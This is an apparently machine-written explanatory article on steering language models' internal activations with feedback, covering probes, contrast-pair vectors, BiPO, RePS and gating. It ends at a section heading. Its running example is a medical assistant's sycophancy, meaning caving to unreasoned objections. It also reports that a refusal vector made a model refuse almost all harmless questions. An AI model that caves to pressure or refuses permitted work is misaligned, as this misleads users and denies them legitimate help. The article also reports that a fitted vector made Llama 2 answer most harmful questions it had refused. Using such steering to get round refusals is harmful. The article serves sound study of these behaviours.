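# Steering Language Models' Internal Representations with Feedback

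## Representations, feedback and context

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Two sets of numbers, weights and activations, determine what it writes. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one conversation to the next. The model computes the activations from the weights and the text so far, so they change with every word. Developers mostly shape behaviour through the weights, by training the model further, or through the prompt, by adding instructions. Activation steering changes the activations directly while the model runs.

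Choosing a change to a model's representations requires feedback, which is information about how far the model's behaviour, or the activations behind it, are from what the developers want. Feedback can determine which change to make, when to make it and how strongly. Deciding when to make it matters because the same behaviour can be right in one context and wrong in another. For example, a hypothetical medical-information assistant should keep a correct answer if a user merely objects to it, but change an answer if the user gives a good reason to think it is wrong. It should also adjust its tone when the user asks. An adjustment that made the assistant firmer or softer in every context would cause it to handle at least one of these cases wrongly.

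### From token to activation

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks each token up in a table and gets a list of numbers, the token's embedding. The list then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's list to another's, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's list separately. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, both parts read the current list, compute something from it and add the result back. For a single token and a model with L layers, the final list is a plain sum:

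h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

Here e is the embedding, and a and m are what the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer add. The running total is the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. An activation has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model turns the total into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

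Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so whatever enters the stream stays there until a later layer cancels it. This makes steering possible. If an engineer adds a vector to the stream at layer 12, layer 13 receives only the total, with no separate signal that part of it came from outside, and every later layer computes from the altered stream.

Attention also lets a user's words influence the reply. When a user asks "are you sure?", the model computes activations for those tokens, and attention copies information from them into the activations the model uses to predict its answer.

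### Why a behaviour may be a direction

A list of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions, and a direction is a way of moving through that space. Layers take weighted sums of the numbers in the stream. A weighted sum changes when the activation moves along one particular direction and stays the same when it moves at right angles to that direction. So if a model encodes a property along a direction, later layers can detect it with a single weighted sum, which gives some reason to expect training to produce such encodings.

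There is evidence that language models often represent a property as a direction in their activations. In word embeddings from 2013, the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists later studies that found directions for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy, the habit of adapting an answer to please the user at the cost of accuracy or sound judgement. It also describes a small network that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. When researchers tried to read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white stone, they got 62–75% right. When they tried to read whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent, they got 99%. The network did represent the stones along a direction, but by owner rather than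 by colour. Researchers looking for a sycophancy direction also risk testing for the wrong property. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the claim that every property has a direction almost certainly false, but accepts that directions approximate some properties well.

The tool for reading a property is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations with known labels. For the medical assistant, the labels might mark which replies gave way to a bare objection and which held firm. The usual probe computes

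p = σ(w · h + b)

where w · h is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The tool for changing a property is a steering vector v, a list of numbers as long as the activation, which an engineer multiplies by a steering strength α and adds:

h′ = h + αv

The simplest way to compute v is to take the difference between the activations for a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in that one shows the behaviour. If v has length 1 and the probe uses the same direction (w = v), steering raises the probe's weighted sum by α. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) call probing "reading" and steering "control".

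Being able to read a behaviour from a model's representations with a probe does not necessarily mean being able to control it, because the probe may have picked up something that only accompanies the behaviour. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) give this as their reason for intervening on a model's weights instead of relying on matching representations in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*

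### Training from feedback

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further, on a smaller and more specific set of examples, so that its weights shift towards producing answers like those. The examples can be model answers to imitate. They can also be choices: people see two answers to the same question and say which they prefer. A reward model is a separate model trained on such choices to give each answer a score r, usually so that

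probability that people prefer A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Developers can then train the language model to write answers that score highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Preference optimisation trains the model to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. Its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses people's choices directly, without a separate reward model. With either method, the model learns the preferences of the people choosing, and *Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes sycophancy as helpfulness that such training has taken too far.

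Learning from feedback and activation steering developed separately. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing agents from people's choices between short video clips, and by 2019 researchers had applied the method to language models. The Plug-and-Play Language Model of 2020 used a classifier to adjust activations during text generation, and in 2022 Subramani and colleagues found steering vectors by numerical search, with a new search for each vector. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues avoided the search by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and adding the difference while the model ran. This method, which they called activation addition, turned a continuation of "I hate you because" into a declaration of love. Li and colleagues had independently used probes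 to decide where in a model to add vectors for truthfulness. Later in 2023 Zou and colleagues named the field representation engineering and reported a gain of 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

### Four places where feedback can act

Feedback can change a model's weights during training. Reviewers compare pairs of the medical assistant's replies to objections, and preference optimisation adjusts billions of weights to favour the replies they chose. The changes then apply in every conversation.

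Engineers can use feedback while fitting a steering vector. The model's weights stay frozen, so the feedback changes only the few thousand numbers in the vector. Turner and colleagues computed a vector from a single contrast pair, without optimisation. Other methods adjust the vector to make the answers people prefer more likely.

Feedback can act on a gate or controller while the model runs. The steering vector stays fixed, and a measurement of the current activation determines whether to add it, or how much of it to add. In Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, the gate compares the activation with a stored pattern for harmful requests and adds a refusal vector only if the match passes a threshold. To get the pattern, they machine-generated 4,050 harmful prompts and paired each with a harmless one. Most of their experiments take under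 an hour to repeat, and most of that time is spent searching for a good threshold and layer.

Finally, users can give feedback in the conversation by objecting to a reply. An objection only adds text, but that text alters the activations behind the next reply. Shapira and colleagues call the resulting revisions in-context updating. They gave four frontier models multiple-choice questions with an added claim in favour of a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. An apparently credible outside source swayed the models far more often than the user did, and the models followed the source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate. The effect of this kind of feedback therefore depends on how well supported it looks. Objections can also supply facts that no developer had, such as the ingredients listed on a box the user is holding.

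| Where feedback acts | Access to weights | Labelled data | Computing time | Undoing it | How narrowly it aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, in training | Permission to change them, directly or through a provider's training service | Usually many example answers or choices between answers | Most of the four: repeated training passes through the model | Restore the old weights or train again | Broadly; the examples can favour a context, but the change is present everywhere |
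| Steering vector, while engineers fit it | Permission to read and alter activations, which usually means having a copy of the weights | From one contrast pair to thousands | Very little for a subtraction, more for a fitted vector | Stop adding the vector | At one behaviour, but on every input |
| Gate or controller, at run time | As for a steering vector, throughout the reply | Examples of contexts that do and do not call for steering | An hour or so to set up in simple cases, then a small cost per token | Switch the gate off | At any context that the activations distinguish |
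| Conversation | None | None | One more reply | Start a new conversation, if the product keeps no memory | At a single claim, which the user picks |

### A specification for the medical assistant

Resisting bad suggestions is especially important for an assistant that gives medical information. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested five chatbots on diagnostic cases. ChatGPT got 57.5% right with a neutral prompt, 43.5% with a misleading cue and 28.5% with an authoritative cue. Grok's accuracy dropped the least, but it still fell from 58.5% to 39.5% with the authoritative cue.

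Developers write rules against this. In its specification for model behaviour, OpenAI (2025) asks that the facts in an answer stay the same however the user phrases the question, and that the assistant never change its stance solely to agree. Rules like these become useful for steering once someone can score how well a model follows them. OpenAI has built tests from its specification, and compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. For the medical assistant, three rules are enough, each with a starting point, a user message and a required result.

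1. Unreasoned objection. The assistant has correctly warned that ibuprofen taken with the blood thinner warfarin raises the risk of bleeding. The user replies that this sounds wrong and offers nothing more. The assistant keeps its answer. It may explain it again, and it may be kind about it.
2. Reasoned objection. The assistant has wrongly told a user that a cold remedy contains no paracetamol. The user copies out the ingredients, and paracetamol is among them. The assistant withdraws its answer and gives the right one.
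3. Request about tone. The user asks for two friendly sentences without the lecture. The assistant writes two friendly sentences, and the warning about bleeding is in them.

The two rules about objections match two measurements in Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. The cave rate is the share of correct first answers that the model abandons under pressure without evidence. The correction rate is the share of wrong first answers that it corrects after seeing evidence. A good assistant has a low cave rate and a high correction rate. The evidence should be presented both as a reference note and in the user's own words, because that is how patients talk and the wording affects the correction rate. All four open models that Ma and colleagues tested corrected fewer mistakes when the same note appeared as the user's opinion. For Google's Gemma, the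 rate dropped from 59.8% to 44.7%.

These measurements leave out two cases. In the first, a user gives a plausible reason against a correct answer. Shapira and colleagues would judge the assistant by the support available at the time, so moving towards a credible but mistaken source can be reasonable. That seems too lenient as the only standard for medical use, and it would be better for testers to count such cases separately. In the second, a user objects to a wrong answer without giving a reason. The assistant should then check its work, and it needs space to do so. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that caving and self-correction rise and fall together when models cannot finish reasoning, but that with full-length replies they no longer do, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. A test that allows only a one-word answer would therefore give a misleading result.

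The tone rule needs its second half because changing a model's tone can change its accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models on answers rewritten to be warmer but keep the same content. Errors on medical exam questions rose by 8.6 percentage points. Training three of the models on cold rewrites of the same data caused no comparable loss of accuracy, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the errors. Asking for warmth in the prompt also reduced accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less consistent. The rule can be tested by asking each question with and without the request about tone and checking that the medical facts agree.

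### Why "be less agreeable" is a bad specification

If a developer replaced all three rules with an instruction to be less agreeable and scored the result by how often the model agreed with users, a model that never changed an answer would score well, even though its correction rate, like its cave rate, would be zero. The instruction also gives no reason to grant a request for friendlier wording. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that two models can have the same sycophancy score but fail for different reasons, and that politeness may look like sycophancy but do no harm. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and flattering praise as distinct behaviours.

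Some models are stubborn in this way. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the rates were 27% for Opus and 98% for Sonnet. Half of the suggestions were wrong, so Sonnet accepted too many, but Opus rejected good corrections. Prompts against sycophancy lowered both adoption rates, as did activation steering in the open models.

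Training can do the same damage. Ma and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to keep correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, the model's cave rate fell by 32.9 percentage points, but its correction rate also fell, by 53.7 points with a reference note and by 48.9 points with the note in the user's words. On questions about little-known people and things, the same kind of training cut the cave rate by 41.9 points but raised the correction rate by about 10 points. The harm is therefore common but not inevitable, and the cave rate alone doesn't show whether it has occurred.

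*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of users' valid corrections. These low rates may partly reflect caution that is reasonable in a medical assistant, because the simulated users gave the right answer without a reason and added that they were unsure. With the paper's own method, which trains the model's reasoning, models accepted 64.8% to 79.6% of valid corrections and still resisted false claims.

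Including both objection rules in the feedback helps but is not always enough. Ma and colleagues trained four models on a mix of examples of holding firm and examples of updating, but the two abilities still did not improve together in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

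## Building a steering vector from examples and preferences

To turn the medical assistant's rules about replies into a steering vector, which is a list of numbers, an engineer collects pairs of replies, one that shows a behaviour and one that does not. The engineer runs both replies through the model and averages the differences in their activations across the pairs. This gives a vector without any training. If that vector is too weak, the engineer can fit its numbers to the same pairs.

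### Averaging the differences

Turner and colleagues computed each vector from a single pair of prompts, so the vector also reflected anything peculiar to those prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used hundreds of pairs instead. The method, usually shortened to CAA, has five steps.

1. Write contrast pairs, usually by giving the same prompt two different endings.
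2. Run every text through the model and record the residual stream at each layer.
3. At each layer, average the activations for the texts with the behaviour, average those for the texts without it, and subtract the second mean from the first.
4. Choose a layer and token positions by adding each candidate vector in turn and measuring the behaviour on new prompts.
5. Sweep the steering strength on held-out prompts and keep the range in which the behaviour changes and the text stays coherent.

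For N pairs, the third step is

v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

where hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the activations for the two texts in pair i. Suppose activations had only three numbers, and the means with and without the behaviour were (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Then v = (1, 0, −1). If the model's activation on a new prompt is (0.5, 2, 1), steering at strength 0.5 gives

(0.5, 2, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 0, −1) = (1, 2, 0.5)

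The second number stays the same because it is equal in both means. The weighted sum v · h is 2 for the mean with the behaviour and 0 for the mean without it. Steering raises it from −0.5 to 0.5 for the new activation. A strength of 1 moves any activation by the full gap between the means, so it is a convenient unit for the sweep.

Averaging also reduces noise. Two pairs might give the differences (1.4, 0.6, −1) and (0.6, −0.6, −1). Their average is again (1, 0, −1), because the second number reflected something particular to each pair and cancelled out.

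The original CAA pairs are multiple-choice questions that differ only in the letter of the final answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses such pairs to look for a sycophancy direction, and keeps 300 other items, balanced between the answer letters, to check that the vector steers. Without that balance, a vector that only made the letter A more likely could pass the check.

Pairs can also consist of full answers. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), each of 100 questions contains a user's mistaken belief and comes with one answer that endorses the belief and one that corrects it. The researchers average the layer-20 activations over all the tokens of each answer, then try ten steering strengths from −6 to 30. They set each model's usable range by checking whether its output has degraded, without considering the sycophancy scores. This is good practice, because choosing a strength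 using the same score that is later reported makes the method look better than it is.

The usual argument is that the last token is the best one to read activations from, because attention has by then copied information from the whole text into it. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) follows this argument and tests every layer of three models. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, instead read the second-to-last token of each response when building an "answer in German" vector from German and English versions of the same exchanges. Middle layers tend to steer best, because early layers still process low-level features of the text and by the late layers the next token is nearly determined.

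### What the pairs put into the vector

Subtraction removes whatever the two sides of the pairs share and keeps whatever differs consistently. If the firm replies in the medical assistant's pairs are also colder than the replies that give way, the vector will make the assistant colder as well as firmer. Users would then lose the friendly tone they are entitled to under the third rule. The two sides should therefore match in warmth, length and vocabulary.

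The situations in the pairs matter as much as the wording. Suppose that in every pair the user objects without giving a reason, and the reply with the target behaviour keeps the correct answer. The vector then points from giving way to holding firm, and the data doesn't distinguish sound judgement from stubbornness. If the engineer adds pairs in which the user gives a good reason and the better reply changes the answer, those differences point the opposite way and would partly cancel the others in the average. The average would keep whatever the two kinds of good reply have in common, if the model represents it. If it doesn't, the engineer needs separate vectors and a gate that chooses between them.

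Even a carefully matched pair of examples can fail to capture the intended behaviour. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined a CAA question about someone who finds buried gold and can either keep it secretly (A) or tell the authorities (B). They placed the letter A after the question, added the averaged wealth-seeking vector and let Llama 2 continue. It wrote that it could not recommend claiming the wealth. The activation at the letter had come from a text that gave A as the answer, but the model was not going to act on that answer. A vector made from such activations may encode the letter, or the content of the option, better than the tendency to act on it.

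*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) improves the pairs by having a model rewrite its answers repeatedly. The model first writes a neutral answer to a prompt, then makes it more sycophantic in three successive rewrites. Three rewrites in the opposite direction complete a scale of seven levels. A separate judge model scored the answers from −10 (extreme rejection) to +10 (extreme sycophancy), and the scores followed the levels closely (a rank correlation of 0.89). Length did not rise steadily with the level, and measures of style such as politeness and hedging changed only modestly, so the rewrites did more than add words or courtesies.

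The scale lets Bohacek and colleagues filter out accidental differences. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large set (about 91 of 65,536 in theirs). They keep a feature only if its average activation never falls as the answers become more sycophantic, or never falls as they become less so. A feature that differs between two versions of an answer by accident is unlikely to keep rising through three rewrites.

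They tested this by training simple classifiers to distinguish sycophantic, neutral and rejecting answers, giving every method the same number of examples. With unfiltered features, the better classifier got 98.3% right on the kind of data it had trained on, but between 90.0% and 96.7% on three new topics. With filtered features, the best classifier got at least 98.3% right on all four. The filter also improved steering against sycophancy.

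The judge gave the supposedly neutral answers an average score of 6.04 on a scale from −10 to +10, so they were already quite sycophantic. If an engineer using ordinary pairs subtracts the mean for such answers from the mean for sycophantic ones, part of the behaviour cancels out. For the medical assistant, it would be safer to write both sides of each pair deliberately than to treat the model's default reply as the side without the behaviour.

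### Fitting the vector to preferences

CAA builds a vector without measuring how adding it changes the model's output. Bidirectional preference optimisation (BiPO), which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses that effect to calculate the vector. Each training example is a question q with two complete answers, a target answer T that shows the behaviour and an opposite answer O. Training adjusts only the vector v and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

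The loss starts from the reward-model formula, σ(r(T) − r(O)). DPO replaces the reward r with a quantity that the language model can supply, namely how much more probable an answer has become since training began. BiPO uses the same idea but measures the effect of the vector instead of the effect of new weights. Write p for the probability the unsteered model gives an answer and pᵥ for the probability with v added to one layer. The gain for the target answer is

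gᵥ(T) = log pᵥ(T | q) − log p(T | q)

and gᵥ(O) is the gain for the opposite answer. Multiplying the gains by a constant β and using them as rewards gives a predicted preference of σ(β[gᵥ(T) − gᵥ(O)]). Training should make this probability high, so the loss is its negative logarithm:

L(v) = −log σ(β[gᵥ(T) − gᵥ(O)])

At the start v is zero, so both gains are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then changes v so that it raises the target's log-probability by 6 and lowers the opposite answer's by 4. With β = 0.1, the input to σ is 0.1 × (6 + 4) = 1, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. The constant β controls how far the steered model departs from the original. With a large β, small gains bring the loss near zero, and further training changes v little.

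This loss only tests the effect of adding v. Engineers often want to subtract it too, and a vector that promotes a behaviour when added does not necessarily suppress it when subtracted. BiPO therefore draws a random sign d, either +1 or −1, for each batch of examples:

L(v) = −log σ(dβ[g_dv(T) − g_dv(O)])

The sign appears inside the gains, where it determines whether the model runs with v or −v, and in front of β, where a minus sign reverses the comparison so that −v lowers the loss by making the opposite answer more likely than the target. If subtracting v had no effect in the example, the loss would be 0.31 on batches with a plus sign and 0.69 on the others, an average of 0.50. Even if adding v worked perfectly, the average could not fall below about 0.35 unless subtracting v also worked, so training has to find a direction that works both ways to get lower. Each training step computes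 the loss on a batch, backpropagates it through the frozen upper layers and adjusts v.

Cao and colleagues compared BiPO with averaging on Llama 2. The unsteered model's answers averaged 1.67 on a 1-to-4 scale of power-seeking. Adding the BiPO vector raised this to 2.38, and subtracting it lowered it to 1.20. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, stayed between 45.4% and 46.0% for all four persona vectors, against 45.9% without steering. The difference from averaging was largest on harmful questions that the model had learned to refuse. It answered none of them without steering or with the CAA vector, but answered 73% with the BiPO vector. This fits the diagnosis from the buried-gold example that when the model would not normally produce the behaviour in its contrast pairs, the activations from those pairs are a poor guide to producing it.

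### Dropping the reference model and most of the tokens

BiPO measures success relative to the unsteered model, which is a weakness when the wanted answer starts out very unlikely. Suppose the unsteered model gives an ordinary answer a log-probability of −20 and the wanted answer −120. Once steering has narrowed that gap of 100 by 50, the bracket in the loss is 50 and σ(0.1 × 50) is 0.99. Further training can then barely reduce the loss, even though the model still strongly favours the ordinary answer. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about requests that are improbable by design, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in answers about programming.

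Their method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), compares the steered probabilities with each other instead. For a wanted answer c and an ordinary answer o, with lengths |c| and |o| in tokens, the quantity to increase is

Δ⁺ = (β⁺/|c|) log pᵥ(c | q) − (1/|o|) log pᵥ(o | q)

An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so dividing by length stops long answers from dominating. The weight β⁺ is the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities in the unsteered model, with a minimum of 1. The less likely the wanted answer was at first, the more weight it gets. The unsteered model still determines this weight, but a small improvement on a very unlikely answer no longer counts as success in the loss.

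RePS also trains for suppression, by removing any part of the activation that points along v rather than subtracting v itself. In the toy case, the steered activation (1, 2, 0.5) has a weighted sum of 0.5 along (1, 0, −1), and removing that part gives (0.75, 2, 0.75). The activation before steering, (0.5, 2, 1), has a negative sum, so it is unchanged. A second quantity, Δ⁻, rewards the ordinary answer under this removal, and the full loss is −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻). Wu and colleagues also vary the steering strength at random during training, which makes the results less sensitive to the settings.

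Engineers still had to find a good strength for each finished vector, which can take hundreds of sampled answers, and adding a vector to every token can make the model worse at other tasks. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) train the strength α and the direction v together. Only their product affects the model, but their individual starting values and learning rates affect whether training succeeds. Based on their analysis, for an activation with n numbers, the starting entries of v and their learning rate should shrink in proportion to 1/√n, while the starting value of α and its learning rate should grow with √n. This keeps the change to the activation from vanishing or exploding as models get larger.

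They then add the vector only to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. The model writes its whole reply without further intervention, but its tokens still attend to the altered prompt tokens, so the vector continues to affect the reply. Adding an averaged vector to four tokens doesn't give the same result, because the best directions for the two kinds of intervention differ.

The table compares these methods on AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must work a given concept into its answers. A judge model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three. The fitted vectors were trained on 72 examples per concept.

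| Method | What training adjusts | Where it acts | Gemma 2, 2B | Gemma 2, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Nothing | Text of the prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 |
| Difference of means | Nothing | Every token | 0.297 | 0.322 |
| BiPO | Vector | Every token | 0.199 | 0.217 |
| Fitting to the wanted answers alone | Vector | Every token | 0.663 | 0.788 |
| RePS | Vector | Every token | 0.756 | 0.892 |
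| Prompt-only vector with preference loss | Vector and strength | Four prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 |

BiPO does worse here than plain averaging, but Cao and colleagues found the opposite with personas and refusals. The tests differ in how far they push the model from its normal answers. Writing a power-seeking answer to a question about power is a smaller change than bringing a bridge into a programming answer, and BiPO's dependence on the unsteered model does more harm in the bridge test. The persona tests seem closer to the case of a medical assistant that should explain an answer again without retracting it.

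Written instructions beat every vector on the larger Gemma model in the table. On Qwen2.5-32B, however, the prompt-only vector scored 1.102 and written instructions scored 1.060. Vectors also do better than instructions when users try to override the developer. Wu and colleagues told models to avoid certain content, then had users tell them to ignore that rule. On Gemma 3 27B, RePS scored 0.734 for suppression, and the better of two prompting methods scored 0.275.

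Steering can severely damage other abilities. Bao and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B to solve school maths problems while steering it to express a concept. Accuracy was 97.0% without steering, 6.9% with a preference-trained vector on every token and 79.2% with the prompt-only version. Some of the loss comes from asking for two things at once, as an instruction in the prompt also reduced accuracy, to 93.4%. However, with prompts of around 1,000 tokens, the prompt-only vector expressed concepts less well than the full version on both Gemma models, though it did better on Qwen. Conversations with the medical assistant could easily be that long, so developers would need to test the vector at the length of real conversations.

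### Tutors who differ in style

Preferences can also come from records of what people wrote, without anyone comparing answers. In *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*, Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) used records of 21 human tutors teaching maths online. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on all the tutors' messages, so that it wrote like an average tutor. For each point in a dialogue, they then used the real tutor's message as the preferred answer and a message from this model as the rejected one.

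Lee and colleagues then trained a single vector v for everyone, with a separate positive strength δᵢ for each tutor i. The loss is BiPO's without the random sign and with δᵢv in place of v. Doubling v and halving every δᵢ would leave every δᵢv unchanged, so they required the strengths to average 1. After training, they scaled the vector for all tutors by one further number, because full strength made the messages too long. Their loss adds up log-probabilities without dividing by length, so longer messages counted for more.

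In the middle of the dialogues, where most of the teaching happens, steering raised the similarity in meaning between the model's messages and the real tutor's from 0.385 to 0.426. A judge model rated the steered message closer in style 58.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. In the opening turns, similarity fell from 0.392 to 0.321, probably because the vector exaggerated the style of routine greetings. Tutors with low steering strengths tended to encourage students and break problems into steps, while those with high strengths were terser.

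It is less clear that the vector captures individual tutors. They all share one direction, so they can differ only in strength, which is how far the model moves along it. The learned strengths barely differ. The numbers that determine them have a standard deviation of 0.106, which puts most strengths within about 10% of the average. Much of the improvement may therefore come from moving towards real tutors in general and away from the fine-tuned model's bland average. Steering with a different tutor's strength and checking whether similarity falls would help settle this. The study also has no human judges and no comparison with a written description of each tutor's style.

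One of its examples is relevant to the medical assistant. The vector was meant to reproduce a brief style, but when a student wrongly proposed dividing 12 by 2, the steered model replied "Yes" with a thumbs-up. Fitting a vector to a style does not keep answers correct unless the pairs or a separate check also cover correctness.

### Chatbots that users can adjust

Users can also set the steering strength themselves. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) built vectors for preferences such as budget versus luxury and touristy versus hipster. They trained a probe to separate example answers for the two ends of each preference, then used the probe's weights, rather than averages, as the vector. Fourteen people then planned gifts, holidays, restaurant visits and meals with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

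Each participant tried four versions of the chatbot. The first had no steering and relied on what the participant typed. The second let the participant set the steering strength with a slider from −100 to 100. The third set the strength beforehand by asking the participant to choose one answer from each of several pairs. The last adjusted the strength during the conversation, so that a complaint about expensive gifts moved it towards budget gifts. An ordinary chatbot would only add that complaint to its prompt, but this version used it to change a number inside the model's computation.

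Bo and colleagues asked participants about their preferences at the start, then measured how strongly the chatbot's answers expressed them. The correlation between the two was 0.59 with choices between pairs, 0.46 with the slider, and a statistically insignificant 0.26 with automatic adjustment and 0.11 with typing alone. Every participant rated a steered version as the one they would be most likely to use in future, but they differed on which. On average, people were no more satisfied and felt no more in control with the steered versions than with the ordinary chatbot. The ranking of the designs is tentative because the study had only 14 participants. For one of them, the calibration by choices wrongly steered the chatbot strongly towards cheap gifts, and they had to keep asking for designer ones.

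Users are the authority on these matters. They are also the authority on the tone they prefer, so a slider would suit the medical assistant's rule about tone. But a slider for how readily the assistant drops a warning about drug interactions would let users control what it presents as fact.

### Relationship-seeking in graded doses

The most demanding use of a fitted vector so far is as an experimental treatment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to chatbots that act like companions by joking, showing emotion, talking about themselves and claiming lived experience. They needed to vary this behaviour in small steps and keep it at the same level for each participant for weeks.

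The researchers generated the training data with three language models, using 240 variants of the instructions, and had another model rate each case for coherence, relevance and realism. They kept the 89% of cases that scored above 7 out of 10. The dataset included multi-turn conversations so that the vector would work late in a conversation as well as at the start. They used 15,896 training examples to fit 32 BiPO vectors to two sizes of Llama 3.1, and tested them at various layers, training lengths and strengths. The best vector acted on layer 31 of the 70-billion-parameter model. In a calibration study, 297 people perceived a steady increase in relationship-seeking as the strength rose, with little loss of coherence at strengths between −1 and +1.

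A prompt could have requested the same behaviour, but participants might have persuaded the chatbot to stop. When simulated users asked for a different style mid-conversation, relationship-seeking scores moved by less than 0.25 points on a 10-point scale under strong steering, but dropped by 3.9 to 4.5 points with prompts.

For the main trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to steering strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and the participants talked to the model every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session. Participants in the longer trial rated relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than relationship-avoiding ones, though this difference fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations was 6.0 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions,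 and it grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues detected no benefit to emotional or social health.

Engagement and attachment peaked at a steering strength of around 0.5, and people found the strongest setting less appealing. A study comparing only full strength with no steering would have underestimated the effect of the strengths people are likely to encounter, since the typical model released in 2025 behaved as if steered at a strength of about 0.28. As a side effect, the model became more sycophantic as the strength increased.

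The trial also shows a problem with using preferences as feedback. People who choose between two replies in a single session give their first impression, which is when the warmer model appealed to them most. A vector fitted to such choices would steer the model toward a warmth whose appeal, in this trial, mostly wore off within a month. Developers choosing the medical assistant's tone should give some weight to ratings from people who have used it for several weeks.

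### When averaging is enough

Researchers disagree about how good averaging is. Akar cites one comparison in which mean differences beat other ways of constructing vectors and another in which CAA worked less well than earlier studies had suggested. Some vectors fail on many inputs no matter how carefully they are built. Averaging is still the sensible first attempt because it needs only one pass over each text and no training, and an engineer who finds a flaw in the pairs can fix it and compute a new vector right away.

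For the medical assistant, the engineer could begin by averaging over a few hundred pairs and testing the vector at different strengths on new conversations. If some strength lowers the cave rate enough without much loss in the correction rate or coherence, there is little reason to fit a vector instead. Averaging is also enough when the vector is only needed to test whether a layer contains usable information about a behaviour.

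Fitting is worth trying when no strength meets those conditions. Its advantage is largest when the model resists the behaviour in the contrast pairs, as with the refused questions, or is very unlikely to give the wanted answers before steering. It also makes sense when many people will rely on finely graded strengths, as in the relationship-seeking trial. Most of the computation goes into searching for good settings. Wu and colleagues ran 72 training configurations for each combination of method and loss on the smaller Gemma models. Bao and colleagues' method needs a similar search only once for each layer of a model, so the computation per vector falls as a developer builds more vectors.

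The choice of loss is secondary. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, fitting a vector to the wanted answers alone raised the score from 0.322 to 0.788, and adding rejected answers through RePS raised it by another 0.104. An engineer with only good examples can get most of the benefit on a similar task. Rejected answers matter more for the assistant's objection rules, because the reply to avoid often sounds as fluent and polite as the right one, and only the rejected answers in the data show the difference.

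## Steering only in the contexts that need it

Adding a steering vector at a constant strength changes every answer, however carefully the vector is built. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) added a refusal vector to every prompt they gave Llama 3.1 8B. The model refused all the disguised harmful requests in seven families of attack, but the share of safe questions it answered in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound alarming, fell from 92.4% to 4.0%.

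A vector that made the medical assistant firmer would need a gate for the same reason, so that it acts only on bare objections.

### A threshold on a similarity score

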